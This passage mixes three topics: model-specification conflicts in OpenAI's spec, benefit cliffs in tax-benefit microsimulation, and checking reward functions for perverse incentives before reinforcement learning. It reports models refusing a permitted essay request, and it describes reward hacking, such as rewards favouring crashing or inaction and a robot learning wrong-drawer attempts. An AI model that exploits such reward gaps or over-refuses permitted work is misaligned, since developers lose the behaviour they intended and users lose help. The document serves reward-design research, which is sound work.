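The researchers then checked whether disagreement points to faults in the specification. Three judge models compared answers from five OpenAI models with the full text of OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. An answer failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column in the table covers 1,000 requests.

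| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

If five answers differ widely, it's unsurprising that one of them breaks a rule. The last row is more informative because all five failed 4.6 times as often when OpenAI's models disagreed, even though more varied answers should be likelier to include one that complies. This ratio is rough because the first column contains only about 11 requests on which all five failed. In another comparison, all five failed on 0.7% of requests with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

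Even in that last group, at least one model complied with about 90% of the requests. Most disagreement therefore doesn't come from principles that are impossible to satisfy together. Where all five models fail, the cause may be the specification or something in how OpenAI trained them all.

Disagreement between models also misses some conflicts. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation because OpenAI's rules called for presenting any point of view on request and included a similar example in which the model should help a tobacco company with a business plan. They argue partly that vaccines are politically controversial, which has no bearing on whether the essay's claims would be true. But the tobacco example does make it hard to tell which rule should take priority.

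The 17.9% in the first row are requests on which the models gave very different answers that all passed. For example, when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. A grader that only checks compliance would give a bare refusal the same reward as the more helpful reply.

The judges also often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 48.1% of answers, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, compared with the 52% or so expected by chance at these failure rates. That gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the curriculum because it contained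 nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science. The researchers reasonably treat such disagreements as signs of unclear wording, but the disagreements also make the failure rates in the table less certain.

The study's design limits what it can show about combinations. Even its random requests set two values against each other, so it has no single-value requests for comparison. The researchers also didn't rewrite a conflicting principle and retrain a model to see whether the disagreement went away. The requests are deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't show how often ordinary users run into conflicts. Requests involving serious biological or chemical risks are underrepresented because the models that wrote the requests often refused to produce them.

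### What the October 2026 Model Spec puts first

OpenAI reorganized its specification on October 29, 2026, around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about what they do, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company calls faithfulness the foundation. Firm safety limits still override what a user wants, so the five values are not strictly ranked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the values often conflict.

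The specification ranks instructions more clearly. Only the specification can contain root-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override. Developers direct their own applications within those rules, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Defaults rank below these instructions. Only a user's explicit instruction can override some of them, while context alone can override the weakest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this chain of command by arguing that a model should not use its own view of what benefits humanity to decide which instructions to obey.

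Such a ranking can settle conflicts between levels. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that a model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a developer requires formal replies, the model should stay formal even if a user has enjoyed jokes in the past. This also addresses part of what went wrong with GPT-4o. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a model may take a side when asked, but should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

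Moving a principle to another level of authority can change which instruction takes precedence. OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

The ranking can't resolve a conflict between two principles at the same level. Zhang and colleagues found such a conflict between assuming good intentions and restricting risky information. A ranking also can't determine whether a request is risky enough for a safety rule to apply.

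Even a single value can lead to conflicting demands. The new text warns against following instructions only literally, and also against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Both would be failures of faithfulness. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should leave the decision to them. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how hard the model should press the point. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. In one example reported by KIberblick, an agent that pays invoices automatically still asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. This example has the weakness Mowshowitz describes, because almost any of the five values would lead to the same answer.

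If OpenAI had ranked all five values strictly, the lower values would almost never count. Under a strict ranking, the second value matters only when two options tie on the first, and exact ties are rare when scores vary finely. A model that put harm minimization first in this way would refuse any request that carried even slightly more risk than refusing. Firm limits with room for judgment inside them avoid this problem in the same way as the constraints discussed earlier.

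A ranking on paper also has to survive its conversion into a reward. Suppose the top principle is one term in a weighted sum with n lower-ranked terms, each ranging from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1. To guarantee that the lower terms can never outvote the top one, its weight W must satisfy

W > n / δ

where δ is the difference in the top term's average score between following the principle and violating it. With a perfect pass-or-fail grader, δ is 1, so four lower terms require a weight above 4. If the grader is wrong 30% of the time in both directions, δ shrinks to 0.4 and the weight must exceed 10. Adding a fifth term raises this to 12.5, so a weight of 11 that was sufficient before the addition no longer guarantees the ranking. OpenAI's rules already told models not to be sycophantic when it added user ratings to GPT-4o's reward.

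## How microsimulation finds benefit cliffs and poverty traps

Economists use microsimulation to find the incentives that overlapping tax and benefit programs create. They compute each household's taxes and benefits from the programs' rules, written as code.

Checking one program is not enough, as a case described in *Taxes and the Poor* (Dickert, Houser and Scholz, 1994) shows. The economist Milton Friedman had insisted that a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes, should take back no more than 50 cents of each extra dollar they earn. President Nixon's version, the Family Assistance Plan, had a rate of exactly 50%. But as families earned more, they would also have lost food stamps and paid payroll and state income taxes, so the combined rate would have exceeded Friedman's limit.

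### From rules to a rate

A model of this kind starts with code for each program, covering who qualifies, how much they receive and how the amount changes with income. An analyst enters one household, with its members' ages, its state, its rent and its earnings E. The model computes net resources N(E), which are earnings plus all benefits minus all taxes. The analyst then raises earnings by an amount s, recomputes every program, and divides the loss by the raise:

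Effective marginal tax rate = 1 − [N(E + s) − N(E)] / s

If a $2,000 raise increases a household's net resources by $1,600, the household loses $400 of the raise and the rate is 20%. A rate above 100% means the raise leaves the household poorer. A negative rate means the household gains more than the raise, usually because extra earnings bring a larger tax credit.

For someone deciding whether to work at all, the relevant number is the participation tax rate. It compares a job that pays w with no job:

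Participation tax rate = 1 − [N(w) − N(0)] / w

Ollonqvist, Tervola and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for Behavioral Effects in Microsimulation*, computed both rates with Finland's national model, which uses administrative records on about 800,000 people. The participation tax rate depends on what an unemployed person would earn in work, which nobody observes, so they predicted it from age, education, work history and similar facts. The average participation tax rate was 66%, so a typical person who took a job kept about a third of the pay. Effective marginal tax rates were mostly between 30% and 55%. The gap makes sense because people lose unemployment benefits when they start work, not when they work a little more.

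The formulas are simple but hard to code correctly. *Helping People with Low Incomes Navigate Benefit Cliffs* describes a calculator that Chien, Hartig and Chamberlain (2023) built for two US states, one county and Washington, D.C. The pandemic began while they were working, so they had to recode the tax rules when Congress expanded credits and again when the expansions expired. Programmers without a background in benefits policy did not realize how sensitive the results were to small details of the rules. The finished calculator could not handle foster children, veterans or anyone over 64.

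### A cliff in a made-up household

Suppose a household pays 15% tax on all its earnings. With no earnings, it would receive $9,600 a year in food benefits and $12,000 in housing benefits. Each extra dollar of earnings reduces the food benefit by 24 cents and the housing benefit by 30 cents, so both reach zero at $40,000. Below that level, the combined rate is 15 + 24 + 30 = 69%, so the household keeps 31 cents of each extra dollar.

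The household also receives a child care benefit worth $3,000, which stops completely when earnings reach $30,000. The table shows a $200 raise that crosses that threshold.

| | Earning $29,900 | Earning $30,100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $29,900 | $30,100 | +$200 |
| Tax | −$4,485 | −$4,515 | −$30 |
| Food benefit | $2,424 | $2,376 | −$48 |
| Housing benefit | $3,030 | $2,970 | −$60 |
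| Child care benefit | $3,000 | $0 | −$3,000 |
| Net resources | $33,869 | $30,931 | −$2,938 |

This is a benefit cliff, an income at which a small raise causes a larger loss of benefits. The household doesn't get back to $33,869 until it earns about $39,600, roughly $9,700 more than before the raise. That range of earnings is a poverty trap, where more work brings little or no net gain. The participation tax rate also jumps at the cliff, from 69% for a job paying $29,900 to 79% for one paying $30,100.

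The last column shows how much of the loss comes from each program. The child care benefit accounts for the size of the drop, but the food and housing benefits make the trap nearly three times as wide, although neither contains a cliff. Without those two benefits, the household would pay only the 15% tax, keep 85 cents of each extra dollar, and make up the loss after earning about $3,500 more.

### When one program counts another's payments

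So far each benefit has depended only on earnings, so the losses add up, like the two deductions in the question-answering example. Real programs often count each other's payments as income. Suppose the food program treats the housing benefit like earnings. An extra dollar of earnings reduces the housing benefit by 30 cents, so the food program's measure of income rises by only 70 cents, and the food benefit falls by 0.24 × 70 = 16.8 cents. Together the two benefits fall by 46.8 cents instead of 54.

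Under the lower rate, the household gains more from working only because it has less when it earns nothing, so it is no better off. With no earnings, its food benefit is now $6,720 instead of $9,600, because the program counts $12,000 of housing benefit against it. At $40,000 of earnings, there is no housing benefit to count, so nothing changes.

Dickert and colleagues work through a case from 1990. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families, fell by 66 cents for each dollar earned above an exempt amount during the first four months of work. Food stamps fell by 30 cents per dollar of counted income, which included 80% of earnings and all of AFDC. An extra dollar of earnings therefore raised counted income by only about 13 cents, so food stamps fell by 4 cents and the two benefits together fell by 70 cents. Measuring each program's response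 to earnings separately and adding the results would have given 90 cents.

Because of such links, a model has to compute the programs in the right order, with cash benefits before food stamps. Sometimes no order works because two programs depend on each other, and the model has to solve for both together. For example, AFDC counted the earned income tax credit, a wage subsidy for low earners, as income, but a parent could claim the credit only after earning as much as the family received from AFDC.

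In *Interactions among Social Welfare Programs*, Lewis and Morrison (1988) distinguish four kinds of interaction. One program can change the payments from another, as AFDC did with food stamps. One program can affect everything else the family receives. Several programs' rates can combine into a total that no single program imposes. Programs can also move costs between governments. Their software calculated the exact earnings at which any rule changed, so they did not have to choose the size of a raise to test and could not miss a cliff between two earnings levels.

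The main example was a parent with one child in Pennsylvania. On the first $1,930 of earnings, the parent lost 87.1% to reduced AFDC benefits, 7.5% to payroll tax and 2.1% to state income tax, but gained 2.1% in food stamps, for a net loss of about 95%. After earning $3,455, the family was only $104 better off than with no earnings, counting health insurance at its cash value.

Between $6,214 and $6,968, the total rate was 129%. Medicaid, the public health insurance program, accounted for 83 points of this, food stamps for 36, and taxes for the rest. This is a bad combination in the strict sense, since removing either benefit reduction alone would have brought the total below 100%.

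To see how the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for working parents, interacted with other tax and benefit rules, Lewis and Morrison computed the family's income with and without it. Between $1,931 and $3,455 of earnings, the credit added nothing to the family's income because AFDC fell by the same amount. At $3,455, the credit pushed the family's counted income over the AFDC limit, which it would otherwise have reached at $4,010. For a short range of earnings, the credit therefore left the family slightly poorer. With coded rules, this kind of comparison takes only another calculation, whereas for GPT-4o it would have taken another training run.

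The interaction between governments arose because the federal government paid for all of food stamps but only part of AFDC. If a state let AFDC fall behind inflation, food stamps rose to make up part of the difference at federal expense. Lewis and Morrison had informal evidence that some states took this into account. They also cite earlier work by Lewis on child care. Before 1981, several programs made allowances for what parents spent on child care, and some families ended up with more money by paying for private care than by accepting free care.

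### Invented households and real ones

An analyst can apply the same code to one invented household at every level of earnings, or to a sample of real households at their actual earnings. PolicyEngine's free online tool, *CliffWatch*, uses an invented household. The user enters a state, marital status, number of dependents and starting income, and the tool plots net resources as wages rise, highlights the cliffs, and shows how much each program contributes. EUROMOD, a tax and benefit model for European countries, has an add-on that generates invented households. Gasior and Recchia (2020), in *The use of hypothetical household data for policy learning*, recommend using them to study how policies are designed and how countries differ. They also help analysts find errors in the code, according to the University of Antwerp's *EUROMOD* page.

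Varying the earnings of a hypothetical household can reveal a trap at whatever income it occurs. *Families Emerging From Poverty* (2025), from the National Center for Children in Poverty, follows a hypothetical family of four in New Mexico as its earnings rise above the poverty line. After earning an extra $30,000, the family has only $5,000 more, an effective marginal tax rate of 83%. The example does not show how many New Mexico families have the same earnings, members and benefits.

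To answer that kind of question, the US health department used a representative sample. Giannarelli, Lippold and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Marginal Tax Rates Using a Microsimulation Model*, describe the method, which covered 63,493 households under the rules for 2014. It had five steps:

1. Add up each household's resources, including earnings, benefits and tax credits, and subtract taxes and child care costs.
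2. Give the household a raise of $2,000, $5,000 or $10,000. Part-time workers first got more hours, then more weeks of work. Full-time workers got higher wages.
3. Apply assumptions about what the household does next. For example, it keeps claiming any benefit it still qualifies for and doesn't move to a more expensive home.
4. Recompute every program and add up the resources again.
5. Divide the gain in resources by the raise and subtract the result from 1.

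Some judgments in these steps affect the rates considerably. The researchers counted Medicaid and children's health insurance at half their per-person cost to the government, partly because of research on what the coverage is worth to recipients. Counting the full cost would double the measured loss from this coverage when a family becomes ineligible for it.

Invented households usually receive their income in equal amounts through the year. Giannarelli and colleagues warn that this assumption typically exaggerates the rates many real households face. But a sample of real households may include none of a rare kind, however bad their incentives are.

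### The raise, the claims and the weights

Whether a cliff shows up in the results can depend on the size of the raise. For the made-up household, the rate on a raise that crosses $30,000 is 69% plus $3,000 divided by the raise.

| Raise | Rate when the raise crosses the line | Starting earnings from which it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1,569% | $29,800 to $30,000 |
| $2,000 | 219% | $28,000 to $30,000 |
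| $5,000 | 129% | $25,000 to $30,000 |
| $10,000 | 99% | $20,000 to $30,000 |

A small raise produces very high rates, but for very few households. Under the same rules, a $5,000 raise puts two and a half times as many households above 100% as a $2,000 raise does, and a $10,000 raise puts none above it. The percentage of households that "face a cliff" therefore means little without the size of the raise used to calculate it.

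Exempt amounts have the opposite effect, because they protect small raises. When Dickert and colleagues added $10 a month to the earnings of everyone aged 15 or older, the average rate for households in poverty was 27.3%. It was 37.9% when they instead gave each person a half-time minimum-wage job paying $340 a month. For households receiving both AFDC and food stamps, the average went from 32.7% to 52.8%. In Finland, Ollonqvist and colleagues found that, among people whose rates fell, the 2020 reforms cut the rate by an average of 3.0 percentage points for a raise of 1,200 euros a year and 1.2 points for a raise of 6,000 euros.

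Many families don't claim benefits they qualify for, so they don't lose those benefits when their earnings rise. If the made-up household never applied for the housing benefit, its rate away from the cliff would be 39% instead of 69%. Assuming that everyone claims everything exaggerates how common high rates are, but estimating who claims is difficult. Dickert and colleagues' model had 9.8 million households receiving food stamps each month, compared with about 8.2 million in government records. Giannarelli and colleagues adjusted most programs to match official totals, but not Medicaid, which survey respondents underreport.

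Finally, each household in a survey represents a different number of households in the country, so analysts weight the results. Suppose 50 households in a sample of 1,000 have rates above 100%, and the survey deliberately included extra poor families, so each of the 50 represents 500 households while each of the others represents 1,500. The share with rates above 100% is then 5% without weights and 1.7% with them. A sweep over invented households has no such weights, so the fraction of its points that lie on a cliff depends mostly on which points the analyst chose.

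### How common very high rates are

Chien and Macartney (2019), in *What Happens When People Increase Their Earnings?*, report the health department's results for a $2,000 raise. The median rate for all households was 34%. Among households with children, the median was −22% for the poorest, because their extra earnings increased the help they received. It was 51% for those just above the poverty line and stayed above 40% until income reached twice the poverty line.

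Rates above 100% were much rarer. Among households with children and incomes below twice the poverty line, about 600,000, or 2.5%, would have lost money from the raise, compared with 0.7% of similar households without children. In the group with children, 11% had negative rates, over four times the share that faced cliffs.

Median rates rose with the number of programs. About 3 million of these families received food stamps, two tax credits and public health insurance, and their median rate was 42%. The median was 63% for the 400,000 that also received housing assistance, and 8% for families with no benefits. The 21-point gap between 42% and 63% doesn't isolate the effect of housing assistance, because the two groups contain different families with different incomes.

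Other studies also find that benefit cliffs and very high rates affect a minority of families. ASPE's *Effective Marginal Tax Rates/Benefit Cliffs*, a summary from the health department's planning office, reports that only 3% of families with child care subsidies would lose the whole subsidy if they got a $2,000 raise. CBPP's *It Pays to Work*, from a research group that studies government budgets, finds that rates exceed 80% when several benefits shrink over the same range of earnings, and that only a small proportion of families are in that position. Even in Dickert and colleagues' larger experiment with half-time jobs, the typical rate for AFDC recipients was around 50%, although a tenth of them faced 81.8% or more.

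These figures probably understate the problem somewhat. They count only households that a $2,000 raise would push over a cliff that year, but a family that keeps getting raises may reach one later. The health department also left out people with disabilities, who can lose a lot by working. The figures don't measure how strongly people respond to any of these rates. Still, the typical low-income family with children faces a high, steady rate rather than a cliff, so a search that reported only the worst cases would be misleading.

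### A cliff in force in 2026

The health department's model also left out the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act, which now contain one of the largest cliffs in the US system. Buyers can receive a tax credit that limits what they pay for a standard "benchmark" plan to a share of their income. The credit originally stopped at 400% of the federal poverty line. Congress removed that limit for 2021 through 2025, according to an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fact sheet quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of IRS Fact Sheet 2025-10* (2025). Congress did not extend the change, so the limit returned in January 2026.

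For a single person in most of the country, the 2026 income limit for premium tax credits is $62,600. The health policy research organization KFF calculated in *A Steep Subsidy Cliff Looms for Older Middle-Income Enrollees* (2025) that a 60-year-old earning $62,000 would pay $6,175 for the benchmark plan, or 9.96% of income. Above the limit, the same person pays the full premium, which averages $15,914 in 2026 according to KFF's *How Will the Loss of Enhanced Premium Tax Credits Affect Older Adults?* (2026). A raise from $62,000 to $64,000 therefore costs $9,739 in higher premiums, an effective rate of 487% even before tax.

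Premiums vary widely by state, so a national average hides large differences. KFF's figures imply a drop of roughly $21,600 at the limit in Wyoming and $3,600 in New York, before any help from the state. The cliff is smaller for younger people because their premiums are lower.

A person can also go over this cliff without knowing it. Most enrollees receive the credit in advance, based on the income they expect. CBPP's *Marketplace Enrollees Could Face Surprise Tax Increases Next Year* explains that anyone whose income for the year ends up above the limit must repay the entire advance credit. The average advance credit is $7,800 a year.

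People with incomes between 400% and 500% of the poverty line, just above the limit, made up only 3% of plan selections in 2025 but 27% of the drop in sign-ups for 2026, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026). The cliff will remain in 2027, since that year's table of income shares in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-26* (2026) also ends at 400%, where the share rises to 10.22%. States are trying to offset some of the higher premiums, according to KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026).

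### What it costs to smooth a cliff

The rule that expired shows how a government can remove a cliff. From 2021 through 2025, people above 400% of the poverty line paid at most 8.5% of their income for the benchmark plan, according to the text of the law in San José State University's *36b OBBB Changes*. At 2026 premiums, the average 60-year-old would receive a credit of about $10,600 at the old limit of $62,600. The credit would shrink gradually to zero at an income of about $187,000, so nobody would lose thousands of dollars for earning one dollar more. But the government would subsidize people with six-figure incomes, and everyone between $62,600 and $187,000 would face a marginal rate 8.5 percentage points higher.

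This trade-off is partly arithmetic. Over any range of earnings from E₁ to E₂, the average effective rate depends only on the two ends:

Average rate = 1 − [N(E₂) − N(E₁)] / (E₂ − E₁)

The made-up household has $24,600 with no earnings and $34,000 when it earns $40,000, so the average rate between them is 76.5%. Redesigning the programs can shift high rates within that range but can't lower the average without reducing support at the bottom or raising it at the top.

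The next table compares ways to replace the $3,000 child care cliff, assuming each $10,000 band of earnings contains 1,000 such households, spread evenly.

| How the child care benefit ends | Combined rate where it shrinks | Yearly cost compared with the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually, from $30,000 to $40,000 | 99% | $1.5 million more |
| Gradually, from $30,000 to $50,000 | 84% up to $40,000, then 30% | $3 million more |
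| Gradually, from $20,000 to $30,000 | 99% | $1.5 million less |

The first repair removes the cliff but not the trap. A household that goes from $30,000 to $40,000 never gets poorer along the way, but it ends up $100 better off, the same as if it had started just below the cliff. The second repair makes work pay noticeably more, but it costs twice as much and raises the rate for 1,000 households that the cliff never affected. The third saves money by taking it from poorer families. In testimony on work incentives, the economist Jared Bernstein recommended lowering rates by phasing out benefits over a longer range of earnings, and acknowledged that this increases costs.

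The 1993 expansion of the earned income tax credit made a similar trade. By 1996, the credit was to add 40 cents to each dollar earned, at the lowest earnings, by families with two or more children. When a parent in such a family on AFDC took a half-time job, the effective tax rate averaged about 52%, and Dickert and colleagues calculated that the larger credit would cut it by 26 percentage points. To avoid a cliff, the credit shrank gradually, by 21 cents for each additional dollar families earned between about $11,000 and $27,000. Many of these families were not poor.

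A government can also keep rates low by paying smaller benefits. In 1990, AFDC paid a family of three at most $120 a month in Mississippi and $577 in New York. When people in poor households took half-time jobs, state income tax and the loss of AFDC benefits together offset an average of 2.3% of the new earnings in Mississippi and 9.8% in New York.

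## Calculating a reward function's incentives before training

A benefits analyst can find a cliff before any family reaches it, because the rules are code that the analyst can run on any household. A reward function is usually also code, or a model that developers can run, so they can calculate the reward for a behavior before any agent has learned it. They can then compare it with the reward for the intended behavior.

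### From households to recorded states

This version of the calculation replaces the household with a recorded state and the raise with a change in the agent's behavior. A recorded state is a saved moment in a task, such as a kitchen with one onion in the pot, from which a developer can restart the simulation.

| Benefits calculator | Reward calculator |
|---|---|
| Household | Recorded state |
| Coded tax and benefit rules | Reward function |
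| Raise | Change of behavior from that state |
| Net income | Return |
| Effective marginal tax rate | Reward gap |
| Loss from each program | Difference in each objective term |
| Poverty trap | Range where small improvements lower the return |

The reward gap is the reward for one behavior minus the reward for an alternative from the same state. For a weighted sum, it breaks down by term:

Gap = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

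Each Δ is the difference in one term between the two behaviors. A marginal tax rate is the loss divided by the size of the raise, but changes in behavior have no common unit to divide by, so the gap stays in units of reward.

### Crashing or staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did a simple version of this calculation in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on training simulated or real cars with reinforcement learning, and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

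A reward function can produce this result in two ways. If it rewards progress, the reward for half a trip may exceed the penalty for crashing. If it penalizes elapsed time, a car that stays parked may accumulate a larger penalty than one that crashes and ends the attempt, as happened with the simulated wolf. In both cases, the collision penalty is too small relative to another term, even if it looks large on its own.

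Passing this test is not enough, because real driving involves a chance of crashing. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the indifference point, the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked earn the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the return for each trip. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which success returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. That reward function passes the first test. But p is 50/60, or about 0.83, so a car that crashes on one trip in six and succeeds on the rest has the same average return as a parked one.

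Knox and colleagues convert the probability into a distance:

Kilometers per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

The 0.5 accounts for the half trip the car completes before it crashes. With 10-kilometer trips, the reward function in the example makes a collision every 55 kilometers acceptable. To require 100,000 successful trips per crash, the designer would have to set the return for a crash at −1,000,000.

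Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still score as well as a parked car. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, which the researchers made by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37, but no plausible error in it could account for so large a difference. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. All nine are from research published by 2021, so they are weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

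Knox and colleagues accept that a severe collision penalty can teach an inexperienced policy never to drive, but they argue against weakening the true objective to avoid this. Developers can instead start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

These two tests belong to a set of eight sanity checks. One of the others looks for outcomes counted twice, such as damage to the car when the reward has both a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty. Another looks for shaping terms with no guarantee of safety, which 13 of the 19 publications clearly used. All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. This tuning can remove obvious faults, but it fits the reward to one training algorithm and one training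 length.

### The procedure, step by step

The following procedure combines checks like these with the methods of microsimulation. It is not a published method, and the studies it draws on tested only parts of it.

1. Record states from the task, including those a beginner would reach. For each one, list the intended behavior and every unwanted behavior anyone can think of.
2. Run each behavior from each state and score it separately on every term. If luck affects the result, average many runs.
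3. Flag every unwanted behavior that earns at least as much as the intended one.
4. For each flag, remove terms one at a time, then in pairs, and recompute until the flag clears.
5. Arrange behaviors from worst to best and check that each small improvement raises the return.
6. Change the reward and repeat the whole calculation, because a repair can create a new flag. Only then train the agent.

The list should always include doing nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with penalties for breaking rules and no reward for finishing the task. Task success fell to zero in every run, a result they call the inaction trap. Adding a task reward may not prevent this on tasks where every attempt fails, because only the penalties then distinguish one attempt from another. Developers should therefore compare the reward for doing nothing with the reward for a failed attempt as well as a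 successful one.

Li and Shi suggest four checks before adding a penalty. The penalty should apply to a specific action that a program can detect. The task reward should remain the main reason to act. A matching bonus should reward the compliant action, and the agent should be able to find that action early in training but not fake it easily. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, adding a penalty to the task reward cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Success rates were low, at about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it.

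The question-answering agent shows how removing terms identifies the cause of a flag. The intended behavior is to search four times and answer, and the unwanted behavior is to abstain at once. Abstaining scores zero on every term, so each gap equals the return for searching and answering.

| Reward | Correct answers | Wrong-answer penalty | Search cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
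| Penalty removed | +0.55 | – | −0.20 | +0.35 |
| Search cost removed | +0.55 | −0.45 | – | +0.10 |

Removing either deduction makes searching the higher-scoring option again, so the two cause the problem only in combination. For the wolf, the same method identifies the time penalty alone as the cause. Chasing unsuccessfully for 20 seconds scores 1 point less than crashing immediately. Without the time penalty, it scores 1 point more, but without the collision penalty, it scores 2 points less.

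When the terms are added together, the developer can calculate the incentives by subtracting columns, but when one term gates another, the developer has to recompute the whole reward. Similarly, an analyst has to recompute food benefits when the food program counts housing benefits as income.

Trying every set of terms takes too long when there are many terms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) describes a shortcut for explaining why an agent prefers one action to another. The method adds up the terms that count against the preferred action, then adds up the terms in its favor, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total against it. In the example, 0.55 counts against abstaining, while 0.45 and 0.20 count in its favor, so both are needed. For the wolf, the time penalty is enough by itself.

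Juozapaitis and colleagues applied this to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A safe landing earned 100 points and a crash lost 100, but the shaping terms for speed and distance from the landing pad explained almost all of the agent's decisions. The agent still landed safely, so this wasn't a perverse incentive, but it would be useful to know before changing those terms. Their breakdown covers long-run effects, but it uses the future reward that a trained agent predicts for each term, so developers can't calculate it before training.

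### Automatic checks and single scores

A program can run part of the procedure without supervision. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write reward code for simulated robots. After the first round of training, a program used each new version of the code to score saved attempts. If too few of the successful attempts outscored the failed ones, the program skipped training and sent the code back for revision. On 10 of 12 tasks, policies trained on the final rewards did about as well as or better than policies trained on rewards written by experts.

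The agent maximizes total reward, but this check compares the average reward per step because failed attempts often last longer and collect more in total. Suppose a robot can succeed in 20 steps at 0.5 per step, or fail after loitering for 200 steps at 0.1 per step. Success has the higher average, but failure earns 20 in total and success only 10. Averaging hides this incentive, which is the one behind the circling bicycle and the racing boat, so a reward calculator should compare whole returns.

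Muslimani and colleagues instead reduce the comparison to one number. A person ranks several trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, Q the number they put in opposite orders, X the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only for the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. Adding a potential-based term to the reward doesn't change it if all the trajectories start from the same distribution of states. In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

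The coefficient is useful for choosing between candidate rewards, but it can hide a dangerous mistake. In the driving example, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten returns 4 on average, more than a parked car. Suppose a cautious owner would rather leave the car parked, but agrees with the reward on the other five pairwise comparisons of success, the risky policy, parking and a certain crash. The coefficient is then (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which looks respectable even though the reward favors an unsafe policy over parking. A list of individual flags would show the problem directly.

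### Testing for traps

Flags compare an unwanted behavior with the intended one, but an agent usually moves from one to the other gradually. With the 60% cutoff for software tests described earlier, the return is correctly higher at 60% coverage than at none, but it keeps falling as coverage rises from 0% to 59%.

To find such a trap, a developer arranges behaviors b₀, b₁, …, bₖ from worst to best and looks for ranges where

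R(bⱼ₊₁) − R(bⱼ) < 0

The width of the trap is how far the agent must improve before its return exceeds its starting return. An agent that starts at 20% coverage has to reach 60%, so its trap is 40 percentage points wide.

As with raises, the step size matters. A developer who checks only 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% will see the return dip once and then recover, while one who checks only 0% and 60% will see no trap. The right step size depends on how much the agent's attempts vary. If an agent averages 50% coverage but sometimes reaches 65%, training can reinforce those lucky attempts and get it past the trap.

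### What the unwanted behavior has to beat

An unwanted behavior can become more common during training even when it earns less reward than the intended one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the attempt. Before training, successful attempts scored 0.64 on average and attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61, so the rule in step 3 would not flag opening the wrong drawer. Training still raised the share of wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 25%, while success rose by about 10 percentage points.

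The explanation lies in the other attempts. Most of the robot's early failures accomplished little, and the average score across all attempts was only 0.32. Training replaced these weak attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts, because both scored far above average. For training that stays close to the starting policy, Luo and colleagues show that the probability of a behavior c initially changes according to

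change in log probability ∝ E[r | c] − E[r]

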